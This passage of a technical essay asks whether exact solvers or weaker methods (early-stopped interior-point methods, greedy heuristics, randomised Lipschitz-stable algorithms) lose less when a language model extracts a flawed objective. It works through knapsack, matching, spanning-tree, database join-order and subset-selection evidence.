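However, an exact solver can do even better if someone knows the probability of a misreading. When the true objective is linear, a plan's average true value depends only on the average true coefficients. The plan that is best on average is therefore the exact optimum for those averages, and at least one vertex attains it. In this example, a 1% probability of misreading lowers the average worth of C to about 23.9. The exact solver then chooses B instead of C, which loses nothing if C is worth 3 and loses 0.08 if C is worth 24.1. The optimizer's curse can make the extracted coefficients differ from these averages, but that is not a reason to prefer the interior of the region to a vertex.

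A mixture can be best when losses count more than in proportion to their size. Suppose the user in the one-variable example wants the lowest average squared loss. The barrier solution then does better than the exact one if its distance q from the exact solution is less than 2p, where p is the probability that the extracted sign is wrong. With μ = 0.1, this requires p to be above 19%, compared with 50% when loss is proportional. The best hedge sets x to p when the extracted sign is positive and to 1 − p when it is negative, so a user who expects 5% of signs to be wrong would want a hedge of 0.05. For that user, the barrier solution with μ = 0.01 is at 0.090 and slightly better than the exact solution, but with μ = 0.1 its average squared loss is about three times as high as the exact solver's. Risk aversion justifies some hedging, but the amount depends on p, and μ contains no information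 about p.

The true value can also be concave in the plan itself, as when returns diminish. Suppose one project gets a share x of a budget, another gets 1 − x, and the true value is 1.1√x + √(1 − x), but the language model writes the linear objective 1.1x + (1 − x). An exact solver puts the entire budget into the first project, for a true value of 1.10. The barrier solution with μ = 0.1 gives that project 0.618 of the budget and has a true value of 1.483, close to the maximum of 1.487. The model's error was to leave out diminishing returns, not to misread a sign or a number, and the barrier happens to favour balanced plans too. If returns increase instead, for example with a true value of 1.1x² + (1 − x)², the exact solution is still worth 1.10 but the barrier solution is worth only 0.57.

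### Early stopping as regularisation

An interior-point method stopped on the central path at barrier weight μ falls short of the best value of c·x, but its solution is the exact optimum of c·x + μφ(x). Adding a term that pulls a solution away from extremes is called *regularisation*, and any protection that early stopping provides here comes from the added term. A strong solver that optimises c·x + μφ(x) to full precision therefore gives the same plan and the same protection.

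The barrier is an odd form of protection because its effect depends on how the constraints are written. Listing x ≥ 0 twice in the one-variable example leaves the feasible region and the exact solution unchanged, but doubles the barrier's push away from zero. With c = 0.1 and μ = 0.1, the barrier solution moves from 0.382 to 0.586, and the loss rises from 0.038 to 0.059. Preprocessing may remove such an obvious duplicate, but redundant constraints in larger models can be harder to spot.

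The units of the objective also matter, because the barrier solution depends only on the ratio of c to μ. Expressing costs in euros instead of thousands of euros raises c from 0.1 to 100. The exact solution does not change, but at the same μ the barrier solution is about 0.001, which leaves almost no hedge. A stopping rule based on the relative gap avoids this because the final μ grows with the objective.

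Mandi and Guns (2020), in *Interior Point Solving for LP-based prediction+optimisation*, trained a neural network to predict cost coefficients that lead to good decisions. Training requires the derivative of the decision with respect to the coefficients, but for an exact solution that derivative is zero inside each cone and undefined at the boundaries. They therefore added the logarithmic barrier, which makes the decision vary smoothly with the coefficients. They stopped the interior-point solver once μ fell below a cut-off and computed the derivative at that point. Stopping early saved iterations and kept the second derivatives from becoming too small for stable computation.

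One of their tests scheduled jobs on machines to minimise energy costs, using Irish electricity prices from 2011 to 2013. Training the network only to predict prices accurately gave an average true loss of 13,322. Training it through the barrier, with a cut-off of 0.1, reduced this to 10,774, even though the price predictions were much less accurate. The loss rose to 14,620 with a cut-off of 0.001 and to 21,594 with a cut-off of 10⁻¹⁰.

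In the experiment behind these figures, Mandi and Guns stopped the solver early only during training. For the test decisions, they solved the integer problem to optimality under the predicted prices. They also reported numerical problems at low cut-offs, which may explain part of the deterioration. The experiment supports using a smoothed problem to learn an objective that an exact solver then optimises, but they did not compare smoothed and exact decisions under the same faulty objective.

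### Default tolerances and crossover

In ordinary use, solvers continue well past μ = 0.1. By default, the interior-point algorithm in Gurobi, a commercial solver, stops when the relative difference between its primal and dual objective values is below 10⁻⁸ (*Parameter Reference*). The dual value is a bound on the best possible objective value, so the difference limits how much improvement remains. HiGHS, an open-source solver, has the same default for its interior-point methods (*List of options*), and AIMMS's *Barrier Convergence Tolerance* lists 10⁻⁸ for a related measure of convergence. *Optimization Techniques in Quantum Information* (Desef, 2025) gives the usual range for interior-point methods as 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸. It describes first-order methods, whose steps take less computation but are less accurate, as practical only at about 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴, although HiGHS sets a default of 10⁻⁷ for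 its first-order solver.

On the central path, the difference between the primal and dual values is exactly mμ. The table shows what some tolerances mean for the one-variable example with the sign misread as −0.1. It measures the difference relative to the optimal value of 0.1.

| Relative tolerance | μ at stopping | Solution x | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.999999995 | 0.1000 |
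| 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.99995 | 0.1000 |
| 1% | 0.0005 | 0.995 | 0.0995 |
| 10% | 0.005 | 0.952 | 0.0952 |

At μ = 0.1 the difference would be 0.2, twice the range of the objective. Hedging as much as in the earlier calculation therefore means stopping the solver when almost nothing is known about how good its solution is.

Solvers also have a step called *crossover*, which turns the final interior point into a vertex. In Gurobi, crossover first pushes variables to their bounds and then runs the simplex method to finish. It normally chooses the crossover strategy automatically, and users who want the interior solution must switch crossover off. By default, Gurobi also runs several algorithms on a linear program at once and returns an optimal vertex from whichever finishes first, as its *Parameter Guidelines* explain. HiGHS has crossover on by default, and so does the open-source solver CBC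 according to AIMMS's *Barrier Crossover*.

Some automatic and default settings skip crossover. According to FICO's documentation, the automatic setting in its Xpress solver does so on quadratic problems and after its first-order algorithm. CPLEX also skips crossover on quadratic problems by default, according to IBM's *barrier crossover algorithm* page. AIMMS's *Crossover* describes an automatic setting for the COPT solver that, on linear programs, runs crossover only if the interior solution fails the feasibility checks. A user can therefore receive an interior solution without asking for one, but at default tolerances it is very close to an optimal vertex or, if several vertices tie, to a point between them.

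Loosening the tolerance alone will usually not preserve a hedge, because crossover and its simplex clean-up can still move the solution to an optimal vertex. One has to turn crossover off as well. Some people change both settings to save time. AIT Energy's *Solvers* page recommends running HiGHS on large energy models with crossover off and a tolerance of 10⁻⁴. In *Barrier Convergence Tolerance not met*, a question on Gurobi's support forum, a user had turned crossover off and set the tolerance to 1%, but the final gap was about 10%. The table suggests that neither configuration would help much against a misread sign.

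Stopping an interior-point method before a vertex does not hedge against objective errors in integer problems. A plan that includes 0.57 of an item is not feasible in the original knapsack problem, and branch-and-bound uses interior points only while solving relaxations.

### Early iterates that violate constraints

The calculations so far assumed that every point on the way to the optimum is feasible. This is true of methods that start from a feasible interior point and stay feasible, but such a point can be hard to find. Huang and colleagues describe two alternatives. Infeasible interior-point methods start from a point that need not satisfy the constraints and reduce the violation as they go. The homogeneous self-dual method, which Mandi and Guns used, embeds the problem in a larger one and can start from any point with positive coordinates.

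In both cases the barrier keeps variables positive but does not enforce the equations. In standard form, the knapsack's weight limit is 6a + 5b + 5c + s = 10, where s is the unused capacity. A method that starts with every variable equal to 1 has packed all three items, which weigh 16. Its Newton steps then shrink the violation along with the optimality gap. If the user stops the run after a few iterations, the plan may still be too heavy to carry out, even if its score is low or it looks moderate.

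## How greedy heuristics respond to errors in the objective

A greedy heuristic uses the objective's coefficients only to rank the items, whereas a barrier solution depends on the size of every coefficient. In the knapsack problem, the greedy rule sorts the items by value per unit of weight. After that it no longer uses the values, because whether an item fits depends only on the weights. Two objectives that rank the items in the same order therefore lead to the same packing, even if their values are very different.

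The rule packs A, at 5 per unit of weight, whether B and C are worth 24 each or 1 each. An exact solver compares totals, so it packs B and C in the first case and A in the second. If B and C are truly worth 1 each but the language model outputs 24, the rule's choice is worth 28 more to the user than the solver's. If 24 is correct, the rule's choice is worth 18 less. The rule ignores differences in total value whether they are real or come from errors.

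*Sensitivity analysis of the greedy heuristic for binary knapsack problems* (Ghosh, Chakravarti and Sierksma, 2000) describes how far one number in a knapsack problem can vary before the greedy output changes. With three items, one can work out the limits by hand. In the table, one coefficient changes at a time and the other two stay as extracted.

| Coefficient | Extracted value | Greedy packs A if it is | Exact solver packs B and C if it is |
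|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | above 28.8 | below 48 |
| B | 24 | below 25 | above 6 |
| C | 24 | below 25 | above 6 |

A change of slightly more than 1 in B or C is enough to alter the greedy packing, while the exact packing changes only after a change of 18, the lead of B and C over A. If only C changes, it must rise to move the greedy rule away from A and fall to move the exact solver away from B and C.

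### Two variants of the knapsack

In the original example, the language model read C's value as 24 when it was really 3. Suppose it reads 240 instead. C now appears to be worth 48 per unit of weight, far more than any other item, so the greedy rule packs it first. A no longer fits in the remaining 5 units, so the rule skips it and packs B. The exact solver also packs B and C, so both methods give the user a true value of 27 when 30 was possible.

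The greedy rule avoids this mistake only if the reading of C is between 6 and 25. Below 6 both methods pack A, and above 25 both pack B and C. The rule therefore protects against a moderate overestimate but not a huge one, although the argument for weaker methods is mostly about huge overestimates.

Kumabe and Yoshida analyse a slightly different greedy rule, which stops at the first item that does not fit. With C read as 240, that rule would pack C, stop at A and return a single item worth 3.

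In the second variant, C is worth 24, as stated, but the language model reads B's value as 26 instead of 24. B moves ahead of A in value per unit of weight, so the greedy rule packs B, skips A and packs C. An error of 2 in one coefficient replaces the greedy rule's whole packing but leaves the exact solver's choice unchanged, so the greedy rule is less stable here.

The error happens to improve the greedy rule's packing from 30 to 48, but the opposite error makes it worse. If B is truly worth 26 and the language model reads it as 24, the greedy rule packs A, worth 30, instead of B and C, worth 50. An error of 2 leads to a true loss of 20, while the exact solver loses nothing.

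As in a linear program, an exact solver changes its solution only where two solutions tie in total value, so a small error there loses little value. A greedy rule changes its solution where two items tie in value per unit of weight, and the resulting packings can differ widely in total value. When B reaches 25, the greedy rule switches from a packing worth 30 to one worth 49.

The earlier bound for linear programs also holds here. Because each item is either selected or not, an exact solver's true loss is at most the sum of the absolute errors in the coefficients. For a greedy rule, the bound is this sum plus the rule's optimality gap. With B misread as 24, the greedy bound is 2 + 18 = 20, which equals the rule's true loss.

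### Early choices and later ones

In the knapsack example, one changed comparison replaced every chosen item because there was room for only one or two. In larger problems, an early change can spread from step to step. Suppose seven people stand in a row and each can work with at most one neighbour. The six possible pairs are worth 16, 15, 14, 13, 12 and 11, from left to right. Choosing pairs so that nobody appears twice is a *matching* problem. The greedy heuristic repeatedly takes the most valuable pair still available, so it chooses the first, third and fifth pairs for a total of 42, which is the best possible.

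If the language model reads the second pair as 17 instead of 15, the heuristic takes that pair first. This rules out the first and third pairs, so it continues with the fourth and the sixth. Every pair in the solution has changed, and their true total is 39. An exact solver still chooses the original three pairs, because the new pairs total only 41 even with the error.

A mistake in a late comparison has less effect. If the fifth pair is valued at 10 in the model instead of 12, the heuristic still takes the first and third pairs, then takes the sixth instead of the fifth, for a true value of 41. The exact solver makes the same change.

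Yoshida and Zhou (2020), in *Sensitivity Analysis of the Maximum Matching Problem*, study matching when all pairs count equally and the greedy method takes them in a given order. They observe that the output depends heavily on this order and that the earliest pairs matter far more than later ones. Kumabe and Yoshida (2024), in *Lipschitz Continuous Algorithms for Covering Problems*, describe the same difficulty for algorithms in general, where instability tends to grow at each step if later steps depend on earlier ones.

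### Problems in which greedy is exact

In some problems a greedy method always finds the best solution under the objective it is given, so errors in the objective worsen its results as much as an exact solver's. The standard example is finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points of a network. Kruskal's algorithm goes through the links from lowest weight to highest and adds each one unless it would close a loop.

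The general structure behind this is a *matroid*, a finite set of elements with a rule for which subsets count as independent. Every subset of an independent set must also be independent. If one independent set has more elements than another, it must contain an element that can be added to the smaller set without breaking independence. For spanning trees, a set of links is independent if it contains no loop.

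The second condition makes the greedy method exact. Suppose the task is to find the independent set with the highest total value among those of the largest possible size. Rank the elements of the greedy set and of any competing set from most to least valuable. If the competing set's k-th element were worth more than the greedy set's k-th, its first k elements would form a larger independent set than the first k − 1 greedy choices. By this condition, one of those k elements could then have been added to the k − 1 greedy choices, and the greedy method would have taken that more valuable element earlier. So the competing set cannot have the more valuable element at any position. The same argument works for minimization with the order reversed.

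The knapsack fails this condition because B and C together form a larger feasible set than A alone, but neither can be added to A. The greedy rule's loss of 18 arises in this same comparison.

In a matroid problem, the best solution depends only on the ranking of the elements. An error that preserves the ranking changes neither the greedy heuristic's solution nor the exact solver's, and an error that alters the ranking affects both in the same way, apart from how they break ties. Suppose three towns can be connected by links costing 3, 4 and 5. The cheapest tree uses the first two links and costs 7. If the language model misreads the 5 as 2, both methods choose that link and the one costing 3. The true cost of their tree is 8, which is 1 more than the cheapest.

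### Removing one element

The language model may also overlook an item entirely. Varma and Yoshida (2019), in *Average Sensitivity of Graph Algorithms*, study the effect of a missing element. For an algorithm that returns a set, such as the links in a tree, they define *average sensitivity* as the average number of elements that enter or leave the output when a random element of the input is removed.

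Kruskal's algorithm has low average sensitivity. Removing a link that is not in the tree changes nothing, and removing one that is in the tree brings in at most one replacement. With 100 points and 1,000 links, the tree has 99 links, so the average sensitivity is at most 2 × 99/1,000, or about 0.2. Prim's algorithm, which grows a single tree outward from one point, is also greedy and always finds a minimum spanning tree. But Varma and Yoshida show that, with a natural rule for breaking ties, its average sensitivity can grow in proportion to the number of links. This can happen even when all links have the same weight, in which case the changes don't affect the tree's total weight.

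In the knapsack problem, exact and greedy methods can be equally unstable. Kumabe and Yoshida prove this with an example. A rescaled version has a weight limit of 100, ten large items that each weigh 10 and are worth 100, and ten small items that each weigh 1 and are worth 1. Both methods pack the ten large items. If one large item is removed from the input, both methods fill the space with all ten small items, so eleven items change. The average change over all twenty possible single-item removals is 5.5 items, and it grows in proportion to the number of items in larger versions of the example.

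This instability helps the user. If the language model overlooks a large item, the heuristic fills the space with other items, and the packing is worth 910 out of a possible 1,000. A stable method that left the space empty would produce a packing worth 900.

For matching, a greedy method that considers the pairs in random order is much more stable than an exact method. Suppose 100 people stand in a circle and each can work only with either neighbour. There are exactly two ways to form 50 pairs, so if a pair chosen by an exact method becomes unavailable, the method has to switch to the other way, which replaces every pair. Varma and Yoshida put the average sensitivity of the randomly ordered greedy method at no more than 1.

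The drawback is that the greedy method guarantees only half of the maximum number of pairs in general. In the circle, it forms about 43 pairs on average, whereas keeping 49 of the 50 original pairs would have been both stable and nearly optimal.

The random order is essential. Yoshida and Zhou prove that any deterministic method that guarantees a fixed fraction of the best matching has a worst-case sensitivity that grows with the size of the network, though extremely slowly.

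### Lipschitz continuity

Removing an element is a drastic change. *Lipschitz Continuous Algorithms for Graph Problems*, also by Kumabe and Yoshida, covers changes of any size in the weights. For two weight vectors w and w′, let F and F′ be the sets that a deterministic algorithm returns. The distance between the inputs is the sum of |w(e) − w′(e)| over all elements e. The distance between the outputs is

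Σ |w(e) − w′(e)| over elements in both sets + Σ w(e) over elements only in F + Σ w′(e) over elements only in F′.

The *Lipschitz constant* is the largest possible ratio of the output distance to the input distance, and the algorithm is *Lipschitz continuous* if this ratio is bounded for every graph. The output distance counts each element by its weight so that the ratio does not depend on the units. If it counted the number of changed roads instead, switching from kilometres to miles would change the ratio.

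An exact algorithm can fail this test with only two routes. If both are close to 10 km long, a change of one metre can decide which is shorter. The output then changes by about 20 km after an input change of 0.001 km, a ratio of 20,000, and a smaller change near the tie makes the ratio even larger. The same holds for every deterministic algorithm that guarantees a route within some fixed multiple of the shortest, because as one route gradually becomes longer than the other, the algorithm has to switch abruptly at some point.

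The argument extends to spanning trees and matchings, so plain Kruskal also fails, despite its low average sensitivity. Both knapsack methods fail too if one applies the definition to items instead of links. The greedy rule's ratio is about 396 when C's coefficient rises from 24.9 to 25.1, and the exact solver's ratio is about 301 when the coefficient rises from 5.9 to 6.1.

Randomisation can replace the jump with a gradual change in probabilities. For a randomised algorithm, the output distance is the smallest average distance over all ways of pairing the possible outputs for w with those for w′. Two separate runs could still give very different results, so the paper also considers algorithms that reuse the same random draws for both inputs.

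An exact algorithm gains little from randomness because it can choose freely only among tied optimal solutions. Gima, Kumabe and Yoshida (2025) note in *Courcelle's Theorem for Lipschitz Continuity* that for most problems, neither exact nor deterministic algorithms can be Lipschitz continuous. For those problems, this kind of stability requires giving up some objective value. In the guarantees below, from *Lipschitz Continuous Algorithms for Graph Problems*, n is the number of points and ε is a small number the user chooses.

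| Problem | Guaranteed quality | Lipschitz constant, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum spanning tree | at most 1 + ε times the lowest cost | 1/ε |
| Shortest path | at most 1 + ε times the shortest length | (log n)³/ε |
| Maximum-weight matching | at least 1/8 − ε of the highest value | 1/ε |

No algorithm with the same guarantee for spanning trees can improve on 1/ε by more than a constant factor. The guarantee for matching allows a loss of up to seven eighths of the value, though actual results may be much better. Gima and colleagues get within a factor of 1 − ε for matching on networks that closely resemble trees, with a constant that grows only as a power of log n.

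### Adding randomness or a regulariser

The stable algorithm for spanning trees draws a random cost for each link, between the stated cost and 1 + ε times that cost, and then finds an exact minimum spanning tree for the random costs. The noise in the objective makes the algorithm stable, while the optimisation itself remains exact.

Suppose two towns need one cable and there are two offers, at 10 and 10.2. With ε = 0.1, the algorithm chooses the cheaper offer about 69% of the time. If the language model misreads the 10.2 as 9.8, an exact solver switches to the worse offer, while the algorithm still chooses the better one 31% of the time. With the correct reading, the average true loss is 0.063 for the algorithm and 0 for the exact solver. With the misreading, it is 0.138 for the algorithm and 0.2 for the exact solver. The noise therefore reduces the loss under the misreading by roughly as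 much as it increases the loss under the correct reading, as with the barrier and the misread sign.

The noise does not help against large errors. If the second cable costs 20 but the model lists its cost as 5, its cost with noise added lies between 5 and 5.5, always below the other offer. The algorithm then chooses it every time and loses 10, as an exact solver would.

The matching algorithm in *Lipschitz Continuous Algorithms for Graph Problems* builds on an earlier method by Yoshida and Zhou, which sorts pairs into classes by weight, runs a greedy algorithm in random order within each class and combines the results. Small weight differences within a class have no effect, but a tiny error can still move a pair near a boundary into another class. The newer algorithm therefore also sets the boundaries at random.

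Set cover asks for the collection of sets with the lowest total cost that together contain every required element. The greedy method repeatedly chooses the set with the lowest cost per newly covered element. To make it Lipschitz continuous, Kumabe and Yoshida round the costs and discard some of the options, so that each choice can affect only later choices within a limited range of costs. The bound on the Lipschitz constant still grows exponentially with the size of the largest set. They also give a simpler algorithm that handles each element independently and has a much smaller constant. If no set has more than 10 elements, the total cost is at most about 2.93 times the minimum for the greedy version and about 10 times for the simpler one.

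The *exponential mechanism* also softens a comparison, by choosing each option with probability proportional to exp(c × value), so the choice is nearly random when c is small and nearly exact when c is large. Gima and colleagues use it where an exact algorithm would compare two partial solutions. With c = 0.05, it would choose the pair B and C, with an extracted value of 48, over A, with an extracted value of 30, 71% of the time. Compared with the exact solver, it loses 5.2 in value on average when C is read correctly and gains 0.87 when C is truly worth 3. The randomised choice therefore does better on average only if C is misread in more than 86% of requests.

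Regularisation gives stability without random choices, at least when the variables can take fractional values. Liu, Velegkas and colleagues (2024) describe the basic bound in *Pointwise Lipschitz Continuous Graph Algorithms via Proximal Gradient Trajectory Analysis*. If one adds a fixed, strongly convex term with weight Λ to a linear objective, a perturbation of size δ moves the optimum by at most δ/Λ. Whole-number solutions also need a stable rounding step. The paper's own bounds hold for any algorithm that solves the regularised problem accurately enough, so this stability does not depend on a weak solver either.

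Varma and Yoshida study the problem of separating two points of a network by cutting as few links as possible. They add a quadratic term with weight η to a relaxation that allows fractional cuts. In a network with n points, the regularised solution's total cut exceeds the smallest fractional cut by at most ηn/2. When one link disappears, the solution moves by a distance of order 1/√η, so a larger η makes the solution more stable but can also make the cut larger.

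### Stable solutions of low value

In the papers on stable algorithms, stability is meant to prevent costly reallocations, loss of trust and results that others cannot replicate. A stable algorithm can still have a high true loss, as the rule that always leaves the knapsack empty does, so Liu and colleagues ask for accuracy as well as stability.

Suppose the best matching is truly worth 800 and the coefficient errors add up to 10. By the earlier bound, an exact solver loses at most 10 and delivers at least 790, even though its Lipschitz constant is infinite. The best extracted value is also at least 790, and the stable matching algorithm guarantees about an eighth of it, or about 99. Subtracting up to 10 for the errors leaves a guarantee of about 89. The exact solver keeps the higher guarantee when errors are larger, because the stable algorithm's guarantee falls slightly faster.

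## Exact and greedy methods run on the same flawed objective

Small constructed examples can favour either kind of method, because whoever writes them decides where the error goes. Researchers in databases, statistics and machine learning have run strong and weak methods on the same faulty objective, with errors that came from real data or simulated noise. None of these errors came from a language model, but the researchers could check each result against true sizes or new data, which a user with a single request usually cannot do.

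### Join orders chosen from wrong size estimates

A database query often combines several tables, and the order in which the database joins them can greatly change the running time. To list the ratings of films made by German companies, a database can find the German companies first and look up only their films, or it can match every film with its ratings and discard the films by other companies at the end. Both orders return the same list, but the second handles far more rows. The database therefore estimates how many rows each step would produce, uses these sizes to estimate how much work different orders would take, and runs the order with the lowest estimate. The extracted objective is the amount of work calculated from the estimated sizes, and the true objective is the amount calculated from the true sizes.

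The estimates are often badly wrong. Most systems assume that the conditions in a query are independent, so they miss, for example, that actors born in Paris are likely to appear in French films. In *Query Optimization Through the Looking Glass, and What We Found*, Leis, Radke and colleagues measured the errors on 113 queries about films, with 3 to 16 joins each. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, was wrong by a factor of ten or more in 16% of its estimates for one join, 32% for two joins and 52% for three. For queries with several joins, the estimates were usually too low.

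The researchers gave PostgreSQL's estimates to five methods of choosing a join order. Exhaustive dynamic programming finds the way to join each small group of tables with the lowest estimated cost, then combines these results into larger groups until it has the best order for the whole query. Three greedy methods start with separate tables and repeatedly join the pair that looks best. The first ranks pairs by the estimated size of the result, and the second by estimated cost, which accounts for indexes, the lookup structures that let a database find rows without reading a whole table. The third also ranks by cost but tries a few rearrangements after each join. The fifth method draws 1,000 random orders and keeps the one with the lowest estimated cost.

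Leis and colleagues then recalculated the cost of each chosen plan with the true sizes and divided it by the cost of the best plan under those sizes. A result of 1.42 means that the chosen plan's cost is 42% higher than the best plan's, so the ratio is a relative version of true loss. They did this once for a database with indexes only on primary keys, the columns that identify each row, and once with indexes also on foreign keys, the columns that refer to other tables.

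| Method, using estimated sizes | Primary-key indexes: median | 95th percentile | Worst query | All indexes: median | 95th percentile | Worst query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | 1.03 | 1.69 | 4.79 | 1.42 | 15.3 | 35.3 |
| Greedy by size | 1.01 | 1.85 | 3.42 | 1.84 | 34.1 | 766 |
| Greedy by cost | 1.13 | 1.84 | 2.36 | 2.04 | 20.3 | 136 |
| Greedy with rearrangements | 1.16 | 2.40 | 3.41 | 2.03 | 21.1 | 126 |
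| Best of 1,000 random orders | 1.05 | 7.99 | 42.4 | 2.10 | 77.6 | 3,303 |

With all indexes, exhaustive search is best in every column, and its lead is largest for the worst query. The extra indexes usually made queries faster in absolute terms, but they added a few very good plans that the weaker methods tended to miss.

With only primary-key indexes, all three greedy methods have a better worst case than exhaustive search. The greedy method that ranks by cost picks plans with at most 2.36 times the cost of the best plan, compared with 4.79 times for exhaustive search, but its median cost is about 10% higher. A user who cares mostly about the slowest query might accept the higher median. But each of these worst cases is a single query out of 113, and exhaustive search still does better at the 95th percentile. The greedy methods also lose their worst-case advantage once the database has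 more indexes.

Leis and colleagues do not explain why the worst cases for greedy methods are better in the simpler database. One possibility is that greedy methods make their first choices from estimates for single joins, which are the most accurate. Exhaustive search compares whole plans, so it can choose one because of a severe underestimate for a join of many tables. In their analysis of a query about German companies, for example, PostgreSQL did not choose an efficient first join because it had estimated that many larger joins would return fewer rows than there were German companies.

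The random method's results fit the argument for weaker search least well. In the earlier example with one bad outlier among a hundred options, a small random search usually missed the error. Here almost every plan's cost contains errors, so sampling fewer plans cannot avoid them. With true sizes and primary-key indexes, the best of 1,000 random orders cost at most 21% more than the best plan, so the samples contained good plans. With estimated sizes, the same method chose a plan for one query that cost 42.4 times the minimum. Exhaustive search considered many more bad plans, but its worst choice cost 4.79 times the minimum.

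### Estimation errors against weak search

Results for the same methods with true sizes show how much harm bad estimates do compared with weak search. The figures below are for the database with all indexes.

| Method | Sizes | Median | 95th percentile | Worst query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | Estimated | 1.42 | 15.3 | 35.3 |
| Greedy by cost | True | 1.21 | 4.69 | 21.0 |
| Greedy with rearrangements | True | 1.15 | 4.66 | 21.0 |
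| Best of 1,000 random orders | True | 1.08 | 9.82 | 26.2 |
| Greedy by size | True | 1.55 | 28.6 | 766 |

Most of the weak methods do better with true sizes than exhaustive search does with estimates, so correcting the objective helps more than strengthening the search. The exception is the greedy method that ranks joins by size. Its worst result is 766 with both true and estimated sizes, because it ignores indexes and so ranks by the wrong quantity even when every size is correct.

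Errors in the objective reduce the advantage of exhaustive search without removing it. With true sizes, the 95th percentile for the greedy method that ranks by cost is 4.69 times the exhaustive one, and with estimates it is only 1.33 times as high. The median goes the other way, from 1.21 times to 1.44 times. (These are ratios between percentiles, not averages over individual queries.)

The figures come from the journal version because those in the original 2015 conference paper were wrong. Leis, Gubichev and colleagues (2025), in *Still Asking*, attribute the mistake to a data-handling problem. They again conclude that full enumeration beats greedy ordering and that better estimates help much more than either.

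This evidence is limited because Leis and colleagues did not run the plans in this experiment. They assumed that a simple cost formula applied to the true sizes predicts running time, a reasonable approximation when all data fit in memory. The queries were also handmade and covered a single dataset. On a newer benchmark, according to the 2025 retrospective, estimates for queries with many joins tend to be too high instead of too low.

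### Removing a risky option

In a different experiment, which ran the plans in PostgreSQL, Leis and colleagues made exhaustive search safer by removing the option of a nested-loop join that compares every row of one table with every row of another. This join is slightly faster than a hash join when the tables are tiny, but its work grows with the product of their sizes. PostgreSQL would choose it for an estimated saving of one unit in a million, even though its estimates were often far too low.

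With only primary-key indexes and default settings, about 36% of the queries took at least twice as long as they did with true sizes, and some did not finish in a reasonable time. When Leis and colleagues disabled nested-loop joins that did not use an index, all queries finished and none became slower. They also let the database resize its hash tables while the query ran, so their size no longer depended on the estimate. After both changes, fewer than 4% of queries took more than twice as long as with true sizes.

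The search remained exhaustive throughout. As in the earlier example with reliable and unreliable options, the gain came from leaving out choices with a small estimated advantage and a large possible loss. This required knowing which choices to leave out. The remedy was also incomplete, because 40% of queries were again at least twice as slow once the database had foreign-key indexes.

### Error size and plan regret

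The size of an estimation error is a poor guide to how much worse the resulting plan will be. Leis and colleagues compared two queries that differed only in whether they asked for films by American or German companies. PostgreSQL made similarly large errors on both and chose the same plan for both. That plan cost 35% more than the best one for the American films, but three times as much as the best one for the German films.

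In *When Does q-error Predict Plan Regret?*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) looked for query properties that predict the damage from estimation errors. The *q-error* is the factor by which an estimated size differs from the true one, in either direction. Plan regret is the true cost of the chosen plan divided by that of the best plan, the same ratio as in the tables.

Whether a small error changes the choice of plan depends on how close the query is to a tie between two plans. Let A be the total true size of the intermediate results that only the worse plan produces, and B the same total for the better plan. The smallest error that can reverse the choice multiplies B's sizes by √(A/B) and divides A's sizes by the same factor. If A is 200,000 rows and B is 100,000, the factor is about 1.41. If A is 10 million rows and B is unchanged, the factor is 10. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru simulated small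 random errors and ranked queries by how close they were to a tie. The rank correlation with plan regret was 0.70 on one set of queries and 0.79 on another, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

As the errors grow, this correlation falls to about zero, because the estimates no longer stay near the true values. In the limit, the choice of plan depends only on the random errors and on which intermediate results the plans share. Expected regret is then

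Σ rₖ πₖ,

where rₖ is the true cost of plan k relative to the best plan and πₖ is the probability that the errors select it. Suppose there are two plans and each is equally likely to be selected. If the worse one costs 10% more than the better one, the expected regret is 1.05, however wrong the estimates are. If it costs 100 times as much, the expected regret is 50.5.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tested this measure with four published machine-learning estimators that often make large errors. Its rank correlation with plan regret was 0.54, compared with 0.05 for q-error. When they ran the plans in PostgreSQL and measured regret in running time, the correlations were 0.42 for the measure and −0.16 for q-error. They could include only 123 of the 146 queries in the main test, because counting the true sizes took too long for the rest. The measure also cannot predict which of two estimators will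 do better on a given query.

They did not compare exhaustive search with a heuristic. But the formula shows that when errors are very large, a heuristic can reduce the expected regret only if it is less likely to choose the costly plans. Examining fewer plans does not by itself make those choices less likely, and in the experiment with 1,000 random orders it made the worst cases much worse.

### Best subset and forward stepwise selection

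In linear regression, an analyst predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of variables and often wants to use only a few of them. *Best subset selection* finds the k variables that fit the sample with the smallest sum of squared errors. *Forward stepwise selection* is the greedy version, which starts with no variables and repeatedly adds the one that improves the fit most. Both use fit to the sample as the extracted objective, while the true objective is accuracy on new cases. The two objectives differ because a variable can fit the noise in a sample by chance.

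For decades, statisticians could find the exact best subset from at most about 30 variables. In *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens*, Bertsimas, King and Mazumder (2016) formulated the problem as a mixed-integer program and used a modern solver to handle hundreds or even thousands. In their simulations, the exact method generally predicted better than forward stepwise selection and the *lasso*, which penalizes coefficients in proportion to their absolute size and so pulls all of them towards zero.

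Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, repeated the simulations with more noise. They measure noise by the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance that the variables truly explain divided by the variance of the noise. At a ratio of 1, even a perfect model explains only half of the variation in the outcome, and at 0.25 it explains a fifth. The earlier simulations used ratios between about 2 and 10, which Hastie and colleagues consider rare in noisy observational data, so they used ten ratios from 0.05 to 6. They used a separate validation sample to choose the number of variables or the strength of the penalty for each method.

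Best subset and forward stepwise selection then performed much the same throughout. The earlier study had chosen the size of the stepwise model with AIC, a formula that penalises extra variables, instead of with validation data. That choice explained the greedy method's poor results, so they were not evidence that greedy search itself was too weak.

The lasso did better than the exact and greedy methods when the noise was high and worse when it was low. In one set of simulations with 100 observations and 10 variables, the lasso lost its lead at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1.22. With 500 observations and 100 variables, it did so at about 0.42. With 1,000 variables and at most 100 observations, the lasso often stayed level or ahead over the whole range of signal-to-noise ratios.

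The solver had three minutes for each subset size, so many of the subsets it returned may not have been the best. With 100 variables, it proved an average of about 18 of 50 solutions optimal, and with 1,000 variables fewer than two. It may have found the best subset in other cases without proving it. With 10 variables, however, all subset sizes together took under four seconds on average, so time was not a constraint. That makes the 10-variable case the study's cleanest comparison of exact and greedy search, and the two methods performed similarly there too.

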